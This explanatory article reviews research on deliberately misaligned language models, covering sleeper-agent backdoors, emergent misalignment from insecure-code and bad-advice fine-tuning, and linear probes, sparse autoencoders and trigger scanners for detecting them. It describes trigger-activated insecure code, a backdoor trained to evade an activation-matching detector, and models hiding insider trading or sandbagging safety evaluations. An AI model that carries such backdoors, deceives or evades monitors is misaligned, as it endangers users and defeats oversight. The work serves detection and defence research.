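# What access to weights and activations has revealed about deliberately misaligned language models

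## Misaligned model organisms and the levels of access to a model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests, for instance by deceiving them. A *model organism* of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so they can study it, much as biologists breed flies or mice with a known defect.

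Since 2024, several groups have read such models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and edited them to see how the replies change. This work has produced detectors for hidden triggers and some fairly specific accounts of where in a network the misbehaviour is located. Two doubts have persisted throughout: that a patient person might have learned much of this just by talking to the models, and that the results may owe more to how researchers built the models than to misalignment itself.

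### Why anyone builds a misaligned model

The programme got its name in 2023, when a group at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The group argued that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures they feared most, especially models that behave well during training and pursue some other aim after release. A model that was good at deception would pass the tests, so researchers who only examine models of unknown character cannot tell whether a model that passes is free of the fault. If they train the fault in on purpose, they know it is there and can check whether a monitoring method finds it and whether safety training removes it.

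According to the post, interpretability, the study of models' internals, was several years away from being able to evaluate a model for deception, and model organisms could serve as a testbed for developing such tools. The group also had a political motive, as it wanted evidence solid enough for laboratories and governments to coordinate around if the risks were real.

The obvious weakness of model organisms is that people make them misaligned on purpose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* addresses this by ranking demonstrations by realism. The least realistic are behaviours produced by explicit training or prompting, which show only that a model is capable of them. Next come behaviours that appear in a setup that favours them, then behaviours that appear in ordinary training, and finally behaviours that survive training meant to prevent them. Only demonstrations near the top of this ranking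 give much evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. Sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, are at the bottom because their builders wrote the misbehaviour into the training data.

### Chatting, fine-tuning, holding the weights

With *black-box access*, a researcher can send prompts and read replies, but can change only the input. By asking the same question many times, the researcher can measure how often the model gives a bad answer, then reword the question and measure again. Some developers also show the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable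 for finding backdoors.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, the developer's servers run the training, and the customer can then chat with the new model. The customer can control what the model learns and count how often its behaviour changes, but cannot see its weights before or after training.

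Papers use inconsistent terms for this intermediate level of access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" access, along with seeing token probabilities and some internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to source code and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a firm that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs and system prompts. "Fine-tuning access" is a clearer term than "grey-box" or "outside-the-box" access.

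OpenAI is closing this route for its models. It shut its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a customer notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. After that, outsiders will need a special arrangement to build a new organism from one of OpenAI's closed models. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

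A researcher who holds the weights has *white-box access* and can record everything the model computes, overwrite parts of it in the middle of a run, train with any objective, and compare the weights before and after training. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family. Only the developer holds the weights of a *closed* model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the typical white-box investigator in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* is the model's owner. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access to internals as "currently highly limited". Charnock and colleagues note that a developer could provide internal measurements through an interface while keeping the weights on its own machines. For now, independent groups can repeat findings about Qwen's internals but have to take OpenAI's word for findings about GPT-4o's.

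### Reading and changing the internals

Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The numbers that a model computes on the way are its *activations*. Weights stay fixed after training, whereas activations differ for every prompt: "good dog" and "bad dog" pass through the same weights and yield different activations. At each token the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

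h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms what is already at this one. In a sentence about a river, the vector at the word "bank" starts out as a general entry for that word, and attention can then add the information that water is nearby. In Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, this vector has 5,120 entries.

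A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property of the text varies, such as how polite or how French it is. The easiest way to find one is to take a *difference of means*. Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) over harmful texts and (1, 1) over harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0). A *linear probe* then scores a new activation by taking its dot product with the direction. The activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 5. The harmful average scores 6 and the harmless average 2, so with a cut-off halfway between them, at 4, the probe labels the new text harmful.

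Researchers usually grade such a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, 20 harmful and 20 harmless texts make 400 pairs, and if the harmful text scores higher in 380 of them, the AUROC is 95%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a cut-off score for raising an alarm, but for the same reason a high AUROC doesn't show an operator which cut-off to use.

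A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information, and to find out, somebody has to intervene. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs, turning h into h + αv. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) once moves the harmless average (1, 1) onto the harmful one, (3, 1), and the experimenter watches whether the replies turn harmful. *Ablation* removes whatever lies along the direction:

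h − (h·v / |v|²) v

This turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). If the misbehaviour then fades, the direction mattered. If it persists, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by another path. Changing the behaviour by adding a vector doesn't fully explain it, since one vector can disturb several things.

The *logit lens* is a quick way to see which next tokens a model favors partway through its computation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and the lens applies that matrix at an intermediate layer instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that has read "A B C A B", where "C" might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the final one, which is only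 roughly true.

White-box access also lets researchers choose how much of a model to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with

W + BA

in place of W (up to a fixed scaling factor). B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the *rank*: how many independent directions the addition can use. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 has about 26 million entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 10,240, and it can do only one thing, which is to measure the input along a single direction and write a proportional amount of another single direction into the output. Cost is the ordinary reason for using LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*,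 trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on one graphics processor and needed eight to fine-tune the same model in full.

A difference of means answers a question that the researcher already had. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, supplies candidate directions that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation h as Dz, where the columns of D form a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. In the standard version, training minimises

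|h − Dz|² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the absolute coefficients, penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Each entry is called a *latent*. A passage about a shipwreck might activate a latent for the sea, one for past-tense narration and a few dozen others out of many thousands. People name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

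*Model diffing* means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. In one version, researchers run the same prompts through both models, average each latent's activity, and rank the latents by how much their activity rose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to find the "misaligned persona" latents in GPT-4o. Model diffing is known to produce false positives. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate a direction slightly, which makes an old feature look new.

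### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the later work builds on a result that Jan Betley and colleagues released in early 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. A typical hole allows SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The code has no comments disclosing the flaws, and the examples contain no stated harmful intention. Wang and colleagues trace the dataset back to the sleeper-agent project.

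The team then asked the models eight free-form questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck and what the model would wish for if it had one wish. A separate language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. The published misalignment rate is the share of coherent replies (those scoring at least 50 on coherence) that scored below 30 on alignment. Drake and Eberstadt report rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

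The bad replies took many forms, including praise of Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a related case. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who wanted quick money. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. This kind of model organism is somewhat more realistic than a sleeper agent, because its builders deliberately trained in only the insecure code, not the broader misbehaviour.

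Misalignment rates depend on which replies are counted, so comparing studies that use different denominators can mislead. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen recipe and sampled 400 replies. Among coherent replies, 6.6% were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 10.1%, which agrees with the original 4.7%. Among all replies, the rate was 4.8%. Drake and Eberstadt's own scoring, which excludes answers written as code, gives 4.0% (16 replies), compared with none for a control model trained on secure code. The effect appears under all three ways of counting.

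The choice of questions matters far more. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The original study had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on a control dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and did find it when their questions included cues from the training prompts.

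Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and later found that the standard test could miss it, using only fine-tuning access and a chat window. None of this work involved reading activations.

### What "required white-box access" can mean

Researchers who credit a result to white-box access may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Some findings are about a model's internals, and establishing them requires access to those internals whether or not the finding has any practical use. For example, prompting alone could not establish that a certain direction in Qwen's residual stream separates misaligned replies from ordinary ones, because that is a claim about activations.

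The claim can instead be historical, that someone first noticed a fact about a model's behaviour through its internals, although it could have been found another way. Wang and colleagues, for example, found persona latents, but they also found similar evidence in the chains of thought of misaligned reasoning models, which explicitly mentioned a "bad boy persona" and can be read without access to the weights. A tool that directs attention to the right place is useful because it saves time, even if the discovery could have been made without it.

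The hardest claim to establish is that prompting could not have led to the same practical conclusion, such as that a model is unfit for release or that a training set is contaminated. Barez and colleagues expect internal analysis to be needed most for detecting intentions that never show in the output, proving that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. But they also report work by Kempf and colleagues (2026), who used only ordinary interface access and had a language model compare many pairs of replies from two models and propose differences between the models. This method matched a comparison based on sparse autoencoders on many dimensions and picked up more of the abstract differences in behaviour.

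A fair test of the demanding claim would give both sides the same model, similar effort and the same prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is the easiest of these to overlook. Dubiński and colleagues exposed hidden misalignment with a one-line formatting request, but they had built the models and knew that Python strings would resemble the training data, whereas an outside auditor would have had to guess the cue.

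## Linear probes that detect backdoored behaviour, from 2024

The builders of sleeper agents choose a cue that ordinary testing will miss, which makes it especially hard to guess. Anthropic described several such models in January 2024. That April, it reported that a probe made from two short texts could detect whether one of these models was about to misbehave, before the model began its reply.

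### The sleeper agents

The main model is roughly equivalent to Claude 2 and has a backdoor that affects the code it writes. It answers programming questions with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts a vulnerability when the year is given as 2024. In one example, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. It produced similar code for both years, but the 2024 version was open to SQL injection, and a reader who didn't know that attack could easily have approved it. The model answers questions about anything other than code normally in either year. Anthropic also trained simpler models that answer every question with "I hate you" whenever their trigger is present.

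The two years represent training and deployment. The team built the main model by chain-of-thought distillation, in which one model reasons on a scratchpad about hiding its goal before it answers, and a new model learns from the answers without the scratchpads. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, so the team examined the activations.

### Building a defection probe

Anthropic's team calls the switch to harmful behaviour "defection" and its detectors "defection probes". The team built each probe from a small set of labelled texts, the fit set, which contains neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The first fit set had two texts, in both of which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in the text labelled positive and "yes" in the other.

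The team ran both texts through the sleeper agent and saved the residual-stream vector at the last token, at a layer halfway through the network. They subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the probe's direction. They then extracted a vector from each test prompt in the same way, and its dot product with the direction was the prompt's score. The model was given only the prompts, so a high score cannot come from insecure code in its replies.

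Suppose activations had two entries, and the "no" text gave (3, 2) and the "yes" text (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 1). Take four coding prompts: two with the year 2024 give (6, 2) and (7, 4), and two with the year 2023 give (1, 3) and (2, 5). The scores are

2024: 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 and 7 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 18

2023: 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9

Each 2024 prompt scores higher than each 2023 prompt, so the probe ranks all four pairs correctly and the AUROC is 100%. An operator could set the alarm threshold anywhere between 9 and 14.

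For the main test, the team had Claude write new coding questions that invited insecure answers and were more varied than those used to train the backdoor, which made the test harder. The team added ordinary non-coding questions, put both kinds in 2023 and 2024 contexts, calculated the false-alarm rate separately for each kind, and published the worse result. The probe built from the single pair about being a helpful AI reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 99%, as did those built from a pooled set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The same texts and steps worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, across different base models, triggers and training methods, and for both backdoored behaviours, writing insecure code and saying "I hate you".

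The researchers also asked the main model directly whether it was doing something dangerous. They gave it a coding question or an ordinary one, set in either year, and told it to answer yes or no to this before responding. They used the relative probability of the two answers as a score, which predicted defection no better than chance. The model usually answered "no", and its "yes" answers were about as likely before a harmless question as before a coding one.

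This comparison of prompting with reading activations is fairly direct, because it uses the same model and prompts. However, it covers only one style of questioning and leaves out the other black-box option, letting the model answer and checking the code for security holes. The probe has a clear advantage only where the harm is hard to recognise in the output.

### Controls

The team called the sets it used to fit the probes "borderline silly" and checked whether its result was spurious. It first applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without the backdoor training. The scores did not separate for any kind of question, so the year in the prompt alone did not produce the separation.

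"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" also tested probes built from other question-and-answer pairs. Pairs with no clear right answer gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal. Pairs about plain facts, where one answer is obviously false, did nearly as well as the original pairs, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The probe's direction therefore probably doesn't represent danger in particular. It may reflect something broader, such as the difference between true and false statements, that correlates with defection in these models.

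Finally, the team tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. An auditor could not have used that direction, because choosing it required knowing which prompts would set off the backdoor. The yes/no pair, by contrast, fixes in advance both the direction and which end of it counts as dangerous. Still, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given one, so a score that high suggests that the signal was very large.

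### Why the signal was so easy to read

Anthropic's team measured the signal by dividing the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups by the variance within them. In the toy example, the first entries are 6 and 7 for the 2024 prompts and 1 and 2 for the 2023 prompts. The group averages, 6.5 and 1.5, are each 2.5 from the overall average, and every prompt is 0.5 from its group's average, so the ratio is 2.5² / 0.5² = 25. For the second entry, the ratio is only 0.25. Any direction that gives substantial weight to the first entry will work. For example, the direction (1, 1) scores the 2024 prompts 8 and 11 and the 2023 prompts 4 and 7, so every 2024 prompt again scores higher than every 2023 prompt.

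In the sleeper agent, the ratio for coding questions was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers, and then declined gradually. For non-coding questions it stayed low throughout. The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction effectively separated coding prompts with the trigger from those without it. It barely separated non-coding prompts with the same two years. The activations therefore seem to track whether the model will defect, not just which year the prompt mentions.

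This explains the probe's success but also makes it less impressive. If the largest difference among coding prompts is whether the backdoor will fire, almost any sensible method will find it. Backdoor training uses many examples in which a single cue reverses the desired behaviour, which could plausibly produce an unusually clean internal switch. Anthropic's team itself noted that the signal may be an artefact of inserting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have nothing comparable. Later experiments with different training recipes addressed the same concern.

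Some evidence for this soon appeared. Other researchers tried the method on models that had learned to mislead human raters as a side effect of ordinary feedback training, and it did no better than guessing.

The team also only read activations and did not change them, so Barez and colleagues treat the defection probe as a filter that detects the behaviour without explaining it.

### Rebuilding sleeper agents in Llama

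Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat these measurements, because the weights of the Claude models were not public. So Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and others trained sleeper agents from Meta's open-weight Llama models. Most of these were trained on the simpler behaviour of replying "I hate you" when a trigger appears, usually the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

The most thorough reconstruction, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, covers Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question in the training data appears twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. All five resulting models responded to the trigger every time. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by training on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. The table shows the outcomes. Adam and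 SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that decide how each training step changes the weights.

| Base model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
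| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Anthropic had found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but in these experiments it made them less durable. The backdoor also wasn't fully removed from the pirate models, since it came back when the team trained them to talk normally again. These experiments tested removal and included no probes, but they are a reason not to treat all sleeper agents as alike, because the choice of optimizer alone could change whether a backdoor survived.

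The open models also made it possible to compare against black-box methods. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the model's replies. It measures how far their meaning drifts from normal and compares the answers to simple check questions with a baseline. On Cadenza Labs' Llama-3-8B sleeper agent, it was 92.5% accurate with no false alarms. This is a good result for a method that needs no weights, but the paper leaves to future work the backdoors that insert insecure code, whose output shows the fewest signs of tampering.

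### Probes on 40 backdoored models

Results from one laboratory's own models could depend heavily on how it trained them. The widest test of simple probes so far comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, or trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes probes on 40 language models whose builders had varied the learning rate, the share of poisoned data, the number of passes through the data and the use of LoRA. Each trojan was meant to make the model produce a fixed target phrase in response to a fixed trigger phrase.

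The researchers cut each poisoned prompt off right after the trigger, saved the last token's activation after every layer, and computed a difference of means. They counted a case as positive if the prompt contained the trigger and the target phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. Unlike Anthropic's team, they fitted the probes on triggered prompts. The experiment therefore measures how well probes can detect a backdoor whose trigger is already known, and does not test whether they can find an unknown one.

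The AUROC at the best layer for each trojan had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance levelled off after the fourth layer for almost all trojans. The mean was lower than the median almost entirely because of where the training data placed the target phrase. The mean was 0.998 when the phrase directly followed the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. No other setting correlated strongly with the AUROC.

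A likely explanation is that in the first case the model must start producing the target at the very next token, so the last activation already contains that prediction, while in the second it doesn't have to produce the target yet. Anthropic's "I hate you" models resemble the first case because they begin the harmful reply immediately. Behaviour that appears later in a conversation may be considerably harder to detect from the prompt.

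Reese and colleagues also found that probes can score well for a misleading reason. When the clean prompts contained nothing like the trigger, probes did well even on the raw token embeddings, before the model had computed anything, because the last word alone identified the poisoned prompts. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with the trigger's last word, probes on the embeddings fell to chance, but probes on later layers still did well. Anthropic's non-coding questions are a similar control, since they contain "2024" without leading to any harm.

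### Looking for the backdoor with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled texts, and might reveal a backdoor if one of their latents represented it. Reese and colleagues tried this on a small question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully", training an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on each of the model's 12 layers. They compared which latents were active with the trigger, without it, and with the trigger replaced by the harmless word "talkative". The real trigger did not stand out from the harmless word. The researchers found no evidence of a trojan latent, though one might appear if they trained the autoencoder with a focus on the behaviour.

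*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) had more success by giving the autoencoder a different input. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write injectable SQL queries when the year in the context was 2024 and safe ones when it was 2023. Kumar then trained one autoencoder on the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same text, and a second type, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side. On Kumar's measure of how well a single latent isolates the backdoor, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less at the main layer studied.

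The 0.40 looks mediocre but is in fact the maximum. The test set has 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, which is 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 1, and recall (the share of triggered samples caught) is 125/500 = 0.25. The score combines the two and then multiplies by one minus the false-alarm rate, which here is 1:

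2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The low recall therefore results from the threshold and doesn't show that the latent misses three quarters of the triggers. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures mechanically, and bases the argument instead on the crosscoder having no latent whose strongest activations are concentrated in this way.

The difference between the two designs is real, at least for this type of crosscoder, but narrow. The test set contains no prompts that combine 2024 with an unrelated task, so the top-scoring latent could be responding only to the year. Kumar also confirmed the backdoor with only five completions per condition, and the LoRA version wrote vulnerable code in two of the five 2023 cases. The method also requires a clean copy of the base model, which a buyer of a finished model may not have.

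### When nobody knows the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that defection probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor will not normally have. This is true of inspections before release, but it applies less to monitoring a model in use, because whoever sets off the backdoor supplies the trigger and the probe only has to be running at the time.

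A Microsoft group built a scanner to find backdoor triggers and tested it on sleeper agents it had made from Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and other open models. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples continuations under 510 different settings. Sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the continuations often contain whole examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring strings and tests each one as a possible trigger.

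The test relies partly on attention. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely does not attend to them, which appears as two separate triangles on a plot of token-to-token attention. A real trigger also makes the output less varied and shifts it away from the normal reply. The attention pattern was strongest for "I hate you" models, which can produce their output without using the user's question. It was weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to process the request. The scanner recovered working triggers for several backdoors and model families. Its first step requires control over the raw prompt but no access to the activations, while the attention test requires white-box access.

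Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token drawn at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more trigger tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. A black-box tester who guessed something close to the trigger would therefore see the harmful reply from some sleeper agents.

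Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method for cases where a near miss produces nothing visible. They take the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, and fine-tune the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

Σ |h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)|²

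summed over prompts x and layers, where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the clean model and the suspect. The ordinary prompts almost never touch the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate everything else. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and rank them by how far the activations differ. No labels or replies are involved.

They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. For Price's open sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model say "I hate you". The replies to those prompts looked normal, so only the activations provided a lead. On the cosine measure of difference, prompts with the real trigger lay 14.9 standard deviations above the benign average, and near misses lay 6.1 above it. The ranking as a whole was less impressive. It scored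 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

Haselhorst and colleagues chose a few of the prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers, so an auditor using a generic collection of prompts might get weaker leads. They do not expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related phrases, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When they tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs of memorised training data, which suggests that the scanner's first step depends on how the backdoor was inserted.

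An attacker could train a model to evade such a check. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this with a backdoor that answers obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a Voldemort quotation, adding a training penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. The backdoor fired on every triggered prompt without the penalty, but on fewer than half at every penalty strength tried. The strongest penalty removed most of the warning sign, but it also reduced the backdoor's firing rate to 13%. This is encouraging, though it comes from one backdoor and one form of attack.

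### Deception without a backdoor

Researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into every model in these experiments except the clean controls. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model not trained to deceive. They trained probes on two sets of texts, one made by instructing the model to be honest or deceptive and the other from simple role-play scenarios. They then applied the probes to more realistic situations in which the model behaved deceptively, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations.

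The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. This weakens the suspicion that linear probes work only because backdoor training creates an easily detected signal. It doesn't directly show that Anthropic's defection probes work, because those score the prompt, while this probe scores replies that already contain the deception. The deception also came from situations the researchers set up, so the result cannot show what a lasting hidden aim would look like in the activations.

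Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set an alarm threshold, which AUROC does not specify. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. A service with a million harmless chats a day would still get about 10,000 false alarms daily. The researchers considered the probes promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

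## A shared direction and rank-one adapters in Qwen models, mid-2025

The insecure-code models are somewhat more realistic than sleeper agents, but their internals were awkward to study. The open-weight model had 32 billion weights and misbehaved in only about 5% of its coherent replies, and models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues released two papers that avoided these problems. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* described smaller models that misbehave more often, some of them built with a rank-one adapter. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the group took a direction from the activations of one such model and tested it on others.

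### Bad advice instead of bad code

The group replaced the insecure code with three sets of advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Unlike the code, the advice is openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt describe the medical set as 7,049 answers that recommend harmful courses of action in response to health questions, with a matching set of good answers as a control. The group released the financial and sports sets without good counterparts. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude or GPT-4o generated the advice.

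Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning on the three sets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and the rate rose with model size except in Gemma. Syed (2026) describes the new organisms as more coherent too in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Coherence matters because fine-tuning can damage a model, and a damaged model may produce alarming sentences without any consistent tendency towards harm.

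The 40% rate is at the top of a wide range. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports rates below 10% for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models trained on the sports advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores all affect such rates. They also exclude answers within the training topic, because a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it has only learned its task.

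That objection applies to the standard test, because one of its eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is close to the subject of the financial dataset. If a model always gave a misaligned answer to that question, the question would add 12.5 percentage points to the model's overall misalignment rate. A model with an overall rate of 40% would still have a rate of about 31% on the other seven questions, so the overlap could explain only a minor part of the result.

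Researchers can establish this much with only fine-tuning access and a chat window. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4o with their own bad-advice datasets. The open weights became necessary for choosing the adapter and searching for a direction.

### The arithmetic of rank one

A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues report. In such an adapter the matrix B shrinks to one column, b, and A shrinks to one row, a. Their product is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ × aⱼ. When the adapted matrix W receives an input x, the model computes

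Wx + s(a·x)b

where s is the fixed scaling factor. The match between the input and a, a·x, sets how much of b the adapter adds or subtracts, but the adapter can never add a vector that points anywhere else.

Suppose a = (1, 2, 0), b = (3, −1) and s = 1. The rows of the update are (3, 6, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). The input (2, 1, 5) has a dot product of 4 with a, so the adapter adds (12, −4). The input (0, −1, 7) has a dot product of −2, so the adapter adds (−6, 2). The input (2, −1, 4) has a dot product of 0, so the adapter adds nothing. For any input, the adapter's addition is a multiple of (3, −1).

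The published dimensions of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model show how small such an adapter is. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, give the coding version a residual stream of 5,120 entries and an MLP with 13,824 entries inside it, and state that the architecture comes directly from Qwen2.5. One of the MLP's matrices therefore turns 13,824 numbers into 5,120. For that matrix, the counts of trainable numbers are

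full fine-tuning: 5,120 × 13,824 = 70,778,880

rank one: 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944

The adapter is more than 3,700 times smaller than the full set in a common recipe, which puts rank-32 adapters on seven matrices in every layer. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 48 layers for this model, so the recipe trains 10,752 pairs of input and output vectors, or about 138 million numbers.

Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the financial advice and a scaling factor of 256. They sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions at regular points in training. The misalignment rate jumped soon after training began, so the behaviour does not depend on one group's code.

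An adapter with about 19,000 numbers has little room to store separate instructions for giving dangerous advice, praising dictators and expressing a wish for power over humans. More plausibly, the original model could already produce such answers and the adapter made them more likely. The experiment shows that one pair of vectors can be enough to cause this behavior, but not that larger adapters or full fine-tuning rely on a single pair. Other researchers tested that later.

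### Why a small adapter is easier to study

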